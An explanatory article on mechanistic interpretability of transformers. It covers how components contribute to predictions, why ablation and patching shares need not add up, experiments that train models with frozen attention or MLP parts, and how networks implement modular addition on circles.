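# How Much One Type of Component Reveals About a Neural Network

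## The parts of a transformer and how a part's share is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. It computes these scores using only a few types of component. Embeddings turn tokens into lists of numbers, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers (from "multilayer perceptron", an older and simpler kind of network) work on each position separately.

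Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by working out what its components compute. Researchers often study one type of component at a time, because the architecture already divides the network into units and most of the tools suit one type of unit. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that neurons and attention heads are easy to list, so a program can test each one. Researchers also sometimes leave out a type of component because they understand it less well. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of transformers that much later work adopts, but they used models with no MLP layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far".

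How much a study of one type of component reveals about a transformer depends on how the components' outputs combine to turn tokens into a prediction.

### From token to prediction

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". The prediction comes from the last position, so the token to track is "in".

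The embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "in" becomes the starting vector at the last position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, also adds a vector that encodes the position. At this stage the vector contains no information about the Colosseum.

From here on, each component reads the vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, its value after layer $i$ is

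$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP, and $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding.

Attention heads are the only components that bring in information from other positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

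$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad A_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_iW_Q\,(X_{\le i}W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position $i$, the four $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the vectors that the head compares. The right-hand formula compares the current position with itself and each earlier one, and the softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The left-hand formula transforms each position's vector and adds up the results, weighted by the attention pattern. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and carry information about the landmark to "in".

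Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head moves information from is separate from what information it moves. An attention pattern shows only where the information comes from. A head can put a large weight on a token and still move very little information from it if the transformed vector is short.

An MLP layer consists of many neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in a varying amount. In GPT-2 the amount depends on one comparison between the stream and the neuron's input weights. More recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons, which make two comparisons and multiply the results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula for the most common variety, SwiGLU:

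$$\text{neuron}(x)=\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,\times\, w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first two factors are single numbers, and their product is the neuron's activation. Suppose $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is 3. If $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ is 2, Swish returns about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3. If $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ is −5, Swish returns about −0.03 and the activation is only about −0.1, even though $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is still 3. If $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ is 2 but $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is −3, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. So one neuron can push the prediction in opposite directions on different inputs.

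Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a neuron whose $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both stand for the prediction "review" and whose $w_{\text{gate}}$ stands for "a verb comes next". The neuron strengthens a leaning toward or against "review", but only where the stream already indicates that a verb comes next. Someone who looked only at the output vector would call it a "review" neuron and miss this condition.

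Before each attention or MLP layer reads the stream, and once more at the end, the model normalizes it. Of the two usual methods, RMSNorm is simpler. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, while LayerNorm first subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation. Both then apply learned scaling. Normalization makes each component's contribution depend on what the others write. For example, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) before learned scaling. If another component raises the second entry to 12, the result is about (0.34, 1.37). The component that wrote the 3 still writes the same value, but its contribution has shrunk by more than half. Some neurons appear to act largely by rescaling other components' contributions in this way.

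Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the normalized vector into logits, one per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The final residual stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum if we hold the last normalization fixed. The logit for "Rome", for example, adds up contributions from the attention heads, the MLPs and the embedding.

The residual stream is the sum of what each component adds to it, so one can speak of a component's share. This sum correctly describes a completed run but poorly predicts what would happen if a component changed. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why. Adding a vector to the stream at some layer changes the input to every later layer. Each of those layers then adds something different through its own nonlinear steps, so the terms of the original sum no longer apply.

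### Concepts and neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so even a perfect list of neurons would not be a list of concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a tiny network with only two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping features can interfere, because one active feature looks like a faint version of its neighbors, but this happens less often when the features rarely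 occur together.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version of the same model in which all features are equally important, and classifies the outcomes by how many features the network represents. With $m$ dimensions, the network can represent up to $m$ features without overlap. If it represents more than $m$, features must overlap, and the network may still leave some out or may represent them all.

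Superposition means having more features than dimensions, so it can occur in the residual stream as well as in neurons. Neurons are the more natural place to look for single concepts because each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. Features often don't line up this way, so removing one neuron to measure its share may disturb several behaviors at once.

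### Probing, ablation and patching

Three kinds of test recur in this literature, of which probing is the least intrusive. The researcher records a component's activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing finds many components that merely correlate with a concept.

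Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by replacing the component's output and measuring how the prediction changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces outputs with their mean over a set of similar sentences. This keeps what is constant across the set, such as the fact that a head passes on a name, and removes what varies, such as which name it passes on.

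Activation patching is a narrower test because the replacement value comes from another input. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, one runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value. If the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the other prompt, the same procedure tests for components that carry information about the language. Patching can't detect the effect of anything the two prompts share. For example, a component that establishes that the answer should be a city would not show up in the Louvre test, however much the model depended on it.

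Patching can also be done in two directions. Noising puts a corrupted value into a normal run to test whether a component is necessary, and denoising puts a normal value into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient.

All these interventions also change later components, and the measured effect depends on whether one counts those changes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains the distinction with three nodes, where A feeds B both directly and through C. For example, if A is 4, C is half of A, and B is A plus C, then B is 6. Setting A to zero everywhere lowers B by 6, which is the total effect. Zeroing only the input B receives directly from A lowers B by 4, which is the direct effect. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect when later components compensate for the loss (self-repair). Some authors reserve "total effect" for the effect of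 a change in the model's input.

Whether an effect counts as direct can also depend on which type of component a researcher studies. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects between attention heads using path patching, a method that holds the other heads fixed but lets the signal pass through MLP layers. An effect that counts as direct in a study of heads may therefore include a lot of computation by MLPs.

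### Scoring a set of components

Single components rarely explain a behavior, so researchers assemble circuits, sets of components and connections that supposedly carry it out. Two scores are standard. Let $m$ be some measure of the behavior, usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Write $M$ for the intact model, $C$ for a run in which only the circuit is left working, $\bar C$ for a run in which the circuit alone is ablated, and $\varnothing$ for a run with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues then define

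$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the intact model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit by itself 3, and the model without the circuit 1, faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.25. Ideally, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0, since removing the circuit should leave none of the behavior. Wang and colleagues originally proposed a stricter test, which required the circuit and the model to respond alike to any further knockout, but nobody can try every knockout. Some researchers, including Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the simpler test of removing the whole circuit.

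Both scores depend on the ablation method as well as the circuit. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the result changes with whether one ablates components or the connections between them, and with whether the replacement is a mean or a value from another input. Some combinations put the faithfulness of a well-known circuit above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the ablated remainder of the model was, on balance, suppressing the behavior.

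### Why shares need not add up

Three very small networks show how much a part's measured share depends on the way parts combine. Each has two parts and an output of 10. The first network adds the signals $h_1 = 6$ and $h_2 = 4$. The second, a gated network, multiplies $g = 2$ by $u = 5$. The third, a redundant network, outputs the larger of two signals, both equal to 10. A part's share by removal is the percentage of the output that disappears when that part alone is set to zero. Its share by restoration is the percentage that returns when both parts start at zero and that part alone is restored to its original value.

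| Output | Shares by removal | Sum | Shares by restoration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 + h_2$ | 60% and 40% | 100% | 60% and 40% | 100% |
| $g \times u$ | 100% and 100% | 200% | 0% and 0% | 0% |
| larger of two equal signals | 0% and 0% | 0% | 100% and 100% | 200% |

"60% of the behavior" describes the part itself only in the additive network. In the gated network, each factor is necessary, but neither produces any output alone. In the redundant network, a researcher who removes parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither does anything. The measured share also depends on the replacement value. If the average of $g$ over other inputs is 1, mean ablation of $g$ leaves an output of 5, and its share falls from 100% to 50% even though the network hasn't changed.

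*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the gap between the two kinds of share. A part's removal score always equals its restoration score plus an interaction term. In the toy example, this term is the output with both parts present, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. It is 10 − 6 − 4 + 0 = 0 for the sum, 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10 for the product, and 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 for the redundant pair.

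Chen and colleagues call the three arrangements ADDER, AND and OR gates. They show that a circuit containing only one of an OR gate's two redundant signals reproduces the output perfectly, so its faithfulness is 1. Its completeness is also 1, the opposite of the ideal, because the omitted signal can produce the output on its own. A search that favors small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to discard the signal that would preserve the behavior if the circuit were removed.

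Real models contain the product described in the second and third rows, since gated neurons compute one by construction, but redundancy is more open to dispute. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares redundancy to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, so that neither throw was necessary. He says that nobody had yet shown simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. He thought partly additive effects were more common, and those leave each component detectable. Researchers had already documented backup components, which take over only after another component fails.

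Interactions in trained models can be large. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John have gone to a store and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They traced the task to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later ablated those 26 heads, and the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact (ablating them lowers the difference by 1.44), but they shift the output toward the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. With all heads as "everything", the completeness formula gives the circuit a score of about −0.29.

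The same point applies to the MLP layers in that study. Wang and colleagues left these layers intact in their main experiments. In a preliminary check, they found that the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do it at all when they removed every MLP layer after the first. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would many small contributions that add up, or general damage from deleting so much of the network, and the researchers could not tell from this check which explanation is right. Because the model failed without the later MLPs, the single-layer results are not evidence that those layers are irrelevant.

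These distortions are smaller when the two prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by removal and by restoration on several tasks. When the prompts differed by one word, singular against plural, the two rankings nearly matched in GPT-2 small (a correlation of 0.996). When the prompts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Small changes to the input keep the model close to the additive case, so single-component shares are most trustworthy there and less useful for studying how a model behaves when its circumstances change a lot.

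### Describing, predicting and changing

A study of one component type can aim to describe what the components do, predict how the model will behave, or find a way to change that behavior. Papers easily slip from one aim to another, but the toy networks show why the aims should be kept separate. A researcher who knows exactly what makes $g$ large or small has a complete description of $g$, but cannot predict the output without knowing $u$. The researcher can still switch the output off by setting $g$ to zero, even without knowing what $g$ represents. In the redundant network, a researcher with a full description of one signal can predict that the output will be at least 10, but lowering that signal does not change the output.

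Wang and colleagues found that attention heads known for continuing repeated sequences played an unexpected role in the name task, even though the earlier description of them was accurate. A probe may predict a model's answer from activations that don't influence that answer. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to the residual stream. This often works, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that nothing in the architecture guarantees it, so each such method has to be judged by its own results. Even a sound causal measurement may be a poor guide to intervention. Mueller cites evidence that the components with the largest measured effects are not the best places to edit a model.

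## Training a transformer with one part frozen

Ablation and patching alter a model that has finished training. A researcher can also freeze one part of a transformer at its random starting values and train everything else. If the model still learns a task, learning it did not require training the frozen part. If the model fails, that does not by itself show that the frozen part performs the task in an ordinary model.

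Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) drew roughly that conclusion in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*. They trained four versions of a small Llama-style transformer and compared them on several kinds of task.

### The four models

In the standard model, training adjusts all the parameters. Frozen-MLP keeps the weight matrices of every MLP layer at their random starting values, so only the embeddings and attention heads are trained. Frozen-QK keeps fixed $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the two matrices a head uses to compare positions, and trains the rest, including the matrices that determine what information a head moves.

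MixiT, short for "Mixing Transformer", has no comparison at all. It replaces the attention pattern with

$$I + W^M - \bar W^M,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which passes on each position's own vector, $W^M$ is a random matrix drawn before training, and $\bar W^M$ contains averages of its entries, subtracted so that the weights still sum to 1. This pattern never changes. Position 20 receives the same mixture of vectors from the same positions whatever the text contains. The MLPs, the embeddings and the heads' value matrices still learn.

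Frozen-QK and MixiT both have untrained attention in some sense, but the attention pattern depends on the input only in Frozen-QK. Most of the interesting results come from this difference.

### What each model learned

In the retrieval task, the prompt lists random pairs of keys and values and then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to produce the matching value. The pairs are new each time, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt. In the memorization task, the model instead trains on 262,144 random associations, each with one of 512 possible values, and nothing in the prompt helps it recall the right one. Each value takes 9 bits to specify, so the storage rate is the total number of bits multiplied by the model's accuracy and divided by the number of trainable parameters.

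| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Memorization accuracy | Trainable parameters (memorization) | Bits per trainable parameter | Log perplexity on Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 | 2.78 |
| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 | – |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 | 3.73 |

(In their running text, Dong and colleagues swap the storage rates of Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK. The formula confirms the figures given here: 9 × 262,144 × 0.19 ÷ 394,880 is about 1.13.)

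Frozen-MLP retrieved perfectly but memorized badly, whereas MixiT memorized about as well as Frozen-QK but could hardly retrieve. MixiT did as well as the standard model, or slightly better, at adding ten-digit numbers, modular addition, checking whether parentheses balance, and judging whether a Yelp review is positive. These tasks evidently don't need an attention pattern that responds to the input. A review's sentiment, for example, may be readable from its words taken together, however the model mixes them.

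The last column measures how well each model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. Undoing the logarithm gives perplexities of about 16, 22 and 42. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as surprisingly close to the standard model, though its perplexity is a third higher on Wikitext. The gap was only about 12% on a second dataset, made up of educational web pages.

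### How a frozen comparison can still learn

Frozen-QK's retrieval score looks odd at first because retrieval depends on a head attending to the right earlier position, and training didn't change the matrices that determine where the head attends.

Transformers typically solve this task with an induction head, a head that attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This mechanism requires two layers. Suppose the prompt contains the key 83 followed by the value 256, and ends with 83 again. In the first layer, a head at the position of 256 attends one step back and copies in information about 83. In the second layer, a head at the final 83 puts most of its weight on the position of 256, because that position now carries information about 83, and copies the value. Dong and colleagues found this arrangement in a trained Frozen-QK model.

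A head can form a new attention pattern while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are frozen, because the score between two positions also depends on their vectors, $x_i$ and $x_j$. The embeddings, MLPs and value matrices all shape those vectors. Suppose the frozen matrices multiply the first entry of $x_i$ by the second entry of $x_j$. If both vectors are (2, 0), the score is 0. Training can't change the rule, but it can move $x_j$ to (0, 2), which raises the score to 4. The head then has a new attention pattern, learned entirely through changes outside $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

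Inspecting attention heads alone may not be enough to explain attention, because the learned part of an attention pattern may lie outside the matrices that compute it.

MixiT's attention pattern depends only on position, so it can't adjust to pick out a matching pair that may be anywhere in the list. Dong and colleagues also prove that a single Frozen-QK layer can approximate any continuous function in which each position's output depends only on the input up to that point. They show that suitable values for the trained weights exist, given enough heads, but not that training will find them. In practice, the accuracy of a two-layer Frozen-QK model with four heads per layer dropped when the lists grew to as many as 40 pairs, while both models with trainable queries and keys still solved the task.

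Something similar happens in larger models that start from trained matrices instead of random ones. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) further trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on long texts, with every query, key, value and output matrix in the attention layers frozen. The heads still learned to concentrate their weight on fewer positions, because the vectors entering those matrices and the scaling used in normalization could change. In the models with the widest heads, this training raised the average score on a set of retrieval tests by 7.35 points, and unfreezing the matrices added only another 2.32. But in the models with the narrowest heads, training with frozen matrices didn't improve the score, so the rest of the network can't always make up for fixed attention matrices.

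### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, had already frozen both the attention heads and the MLPs. They trained only the embeddings and the output layer, so training could change how the model encoded its input and read out an answer, but not the computation in between.

These random transformers, with two layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, reached 100% on retrieval, modular addition, ten-digit addition and parenthesis balancing. On retrieval, they showed attention patterns like those of induction heads. Training only the input embeddings was enough for perfect retrieval, while training only the output layer gave 17.7%. Retrieval therefore doesn't require trained heads or MLPs, and MixiT's failure shows that trained MLPs aren't enough for it. The comparison suggests that retrieval needs an attention pattern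 that the embeddings can steer.

Zhong and Andreas attribute the result to "subspace selection". A wide random network computes many functions, and training the embeddings steers the input into a small set of directions in which the network happens to compute the required one. If they are right, width should matter a lot, and it does. At a width of 16 dimensions, accuracy fell to 7.5% on retrieval and 1.3% on modular addition. In another test, a random transformer's error in imitating a smaller network rose sharply as the smaller network grew from 12 to 32 dimensions.

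The random transformer did much worse on tasks that require a lot of stored information. In a memorization test like the one above, it got 4.53% right, while a fully trained one got 80.54%. On simple children's stories, a random model with about 10 million trainable parameters predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The text the random model generated was mostly grammatical, but most of it made no sense.

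### The answer changes with the size of the parts

An earlier machine translation study makes it harder to assign fixed roles to attention and MLPs. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, froze the embeddings, the attention layers or the MLP layers of a Turkish-English model, then repeated the experiment with smaller MLPs, with smaller attention matrices, and on language modeling. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). The last column gives perplexity (lower is better).

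| Frozen part | Full-size translation model | With smaller MLPs | With smaller attention matrices | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 23.2 | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| Embeddings | 22.6 | 22.0 | 22.1 | 118.4 |
| Attention | 22.3 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 47.5 |
| MLPs | 23.2 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 50.3 |

In the full-size model, freezing any one part lowers the score by at most 2 points. Freezing both attention and MLPs, so that only the embeddings are trained, lowers it to 4.4. This resembles the redundant network of the previous section, where only the loss of both signals mattered. Bogoychev concludes that attention and MLPs are largely interchangeable in translation.

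The middle columns suggest why. When the MLPs are small, freezing attention does more damage. When the attention matrices are small, freezing the MLPs does. Whichever part has room to learn seems to take over much of the work. A ranking of components obtained this way therefore describes one allocation of parameters as well as the task, and it doesn't carry over to other tasks either. Embeddings were the least essential part for translation and by far the most essential for language modeling. (In these models the output layer shares its weights with the embeddings, so freezing one froze both.)

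### Is the comparison fair?

Frozen models have fewer trainable parameters, so they might do worse for that reason alone. On the memorization task, Frozen-MLP had about half as many as the standard model. If each trainable parameter had stored as much as in the standard model, Frozen-MLP would have memorized 50% of the associations, but it memorized 19%. The same calculation for Frozen-QK gives 92%, but it memorized 69%. Both models therefore fell short by more than their parameter counts explain, and the real gaps may be larger, because the standard model memorized every association and might have had capacity to spare. So the MLPs matter especially for storage here, but trainable queries and keys matter too, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the two work together.

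This calculation treats all parameters as equally useful, which they aren't. Bogoychev trained a small Estonian-English model in which the embeddings held nearly half the parameters. With only the embeddings trainable, it scored 3.3, against 24.2 for the full model. In Tokui and colleagues' experiment, unfreezing added roughly 2 points, but they note that they can't separate the benefit of training more parameters from the benefit of training those particular ones.

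Training time is another possible confound. In the memorization comparison, Dong and colleagues trained every model for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate, but partly frozen models often learn more slowly. In Bogoychev's translation model with small attention matrices, full training converged after 13 passes through the data, while training attention alone took 196. A longer run might therefore shrink Frozen-MLP's deficit. Model size also matters. With settings chosen to suit the task, Frozen-QK and MixiT memorized everything, as the standard model did.

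A frozen part's random values can still help or hurt the network. When Bogoychev replaced the random frozen attention matrices with diagonal ones that only copy their input, the translation score fell from 22.3 to 19.4, so the trained parts had been using the random ones. But Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy of Zhong and Andreas's random transformer on ten-digit addition dropped from 100% with two layers to about 23% with eight. They trace this to the vectors at different positions growing more alike as they pass through random layers. MixiT, whose random pattern they had scaled to prevent this, stayed at 100% with sixteen layers. A failure after freezing can therefore come from poorly chosen starting values and have little to do with the frozen part's role.

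### What a part can do and what it does

Even a perfectly fair comparison would show only what the other parts can learn when one part stays fixed. But researchers usually want to understand a finished model whose parts all trained together, each adapting to what the others were doing at the time.

MixiT's failure at retrieval generalizes fairly well to standard models because it results from the design. Attention can't pick out the right pair if its pattern doesn't depend on the input. Frozen-QK's success generalizes less well, because it shows only that a model can retrieve without trained query and key matrices. A standard model that did train them may depend on them heavily, and resetting them to their starting values after training would probably ruin the model.

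Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, measured a gap of this kind. They took a model with 144 attention heads, chose the quarter whose patterns varied least between inputs, and replaced each of those patterns with a fixed average. The final perplexity was about 0.7% higher than an unaltered model's when they did this between 25% and 60% of the way through training, and 8.2% higher when they did it after training. The model could learn to do almost as well without input-dependent patterns in those heads, but the finished model relied on them. Freezing the heads early measures the smaller increase, and ablation measures something closer to the larger one.

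The value of a part also depends on the parts around it. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models of about 500 million parameters, with equal parameter counts, in which some or all layers used fixed attention patterns that ignored the input. Perplexity on Wikitext was 84.8 when every layer used fixed patterns, 39.3 when fixed-pattern layers alternated with ordinary attention layers, and 38.1 for a standard model. The fixed-pattern layers contributed to the mixed model's performance, since removing them after training raised perplexity to about 20,000.

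## Embeddings and two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as the hours do on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. MixiT and the random transformer of Zhong and Andreas, both described in the previous section, learned this task. It suits interpretability research because a small network can learn to answer every possible question correctly, and researchers can then compare its internal workings with exact formulas.

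Networks trained on modular addition often place the numbers on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such circles in two networks that then processed them differently. Someone who plotted only the embeddings would see circles in both networks and could not tell which network used which method.

### The circle

Both networks are single-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers as training data. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A has constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight, so its attention heads can add the two embeddings but can't treat one differently depending on the other.

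Each number has an embedding of 128 entries, but most of the relevant structure lies in a few directions, the principal components, along which the embeddings vary most. In the plane of the first two, the number $a$ sits close to the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency, and it determines the order of the numbers around the circle. If $k$ is 1, they are in the usual order. If $k$ is 17, as in one of Model A's circles, each number lies 17/59 of a full turn beyond the one before. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies.

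### Clock and Pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described the first method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. It adds the two angles with the school identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to $a+b$. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit

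$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The identities multiply entries of one embedding by entries of the other. Attention can in principle do this, because a head multiplies the vector from one position by a weight that may depend on another.

Model A's weights are constant, so it needs another method. The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two embeddings:

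$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This midpoint generally lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line it is. The MLP does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, and the logits become

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

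A network can approximately double an angle without multiplication, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is a good approximation to $\cos 2t$. The neurons in these networks can easily compute absolute values. They use ReLU, a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and $|x|$ equals ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$).

The two algorithms add differently on a clock face, where each number $n$ sits at an angle of $30n$ degrees. To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions, which lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the center to the rim. Doubling that angle also gives 30°. The numbers 5 and 8 have the same sum, and their midpoint lies on the same line through the center but on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which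 is again 30°.

| Numbers | Correct answer (modulo 12) | Angle of midpoint | Clock logit of correct answer | Pizza logit of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle and has no angle. The same is true of 2 and 8, whose sum is 10, and of 3 and 9, whose sum is 0. The three pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so the Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock algorithm, can't distinguish them.

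With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce small, unreliable logits. Extra circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Model A's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues cut its embeddings down to a single circle, and 91.4% when they kept the first six principal components, which hold three circles. Model B reached 100% with six components.

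### Telling the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues ran three tests to determine which algorithm each network used. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to a small change in the first number's embedding and in the second's. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the responses usually differ. The average similarity was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B.

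Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on $a-b$, as it does in the table's last column. It is calculated by dividing how much that logit varies among pairs with the same difference by how much it varies overall. A value near 0 means that $a-b$ largely determines the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

They also isolated each of Model A's three main circles and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance each time, and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A is therefore the Pizza network, although one later sentence of the paper swaps the labels. The two formulas share the factor $\cos w(a+b-c)$, and a network that followed the Pizza formula perfectly would still score about 80% on the Clock formula. The 75% is therefore weak evidence for the Clock formula, since a formula can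 explain most of the variance in a network's output and still describe the wrong mechanism.

The choice of algorithm depends partly on the attention heads. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks whose attention was a blend of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended toward the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended toward the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch to the Clock. But the architecture doesn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries with a network eight times as wide, they got one with fully ordinary attention that met their criteria for Pizza.

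### What the MLP does

Zhong and colleagues had established that Model A's MLP doubles the angle, and their evidence came mainly from running the MLP on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons double the angle in networks of the same type.

Nearly every neuron works mainly on one circle and has a characteristic angle $\phi$. It responds according to how the midpoint's direction compares with $\phi$, and its effect on the logits has an angle of almost exactly $2\phi$. Adding up all the neurons for one circle approximates an integral:

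$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve. The doubled angle appears only in the sum over neurons, and in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, that sum was within 3–5% of the exact integral on average. They could also prove from the weights, without running the network on every pair, that the error was below 48–70%, depending on the circle. This bound is loose, but it covers all inputs. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron wrote to the same circle it read from. Among those 100 networks, the measured error was below 10% for 82% of the circles.

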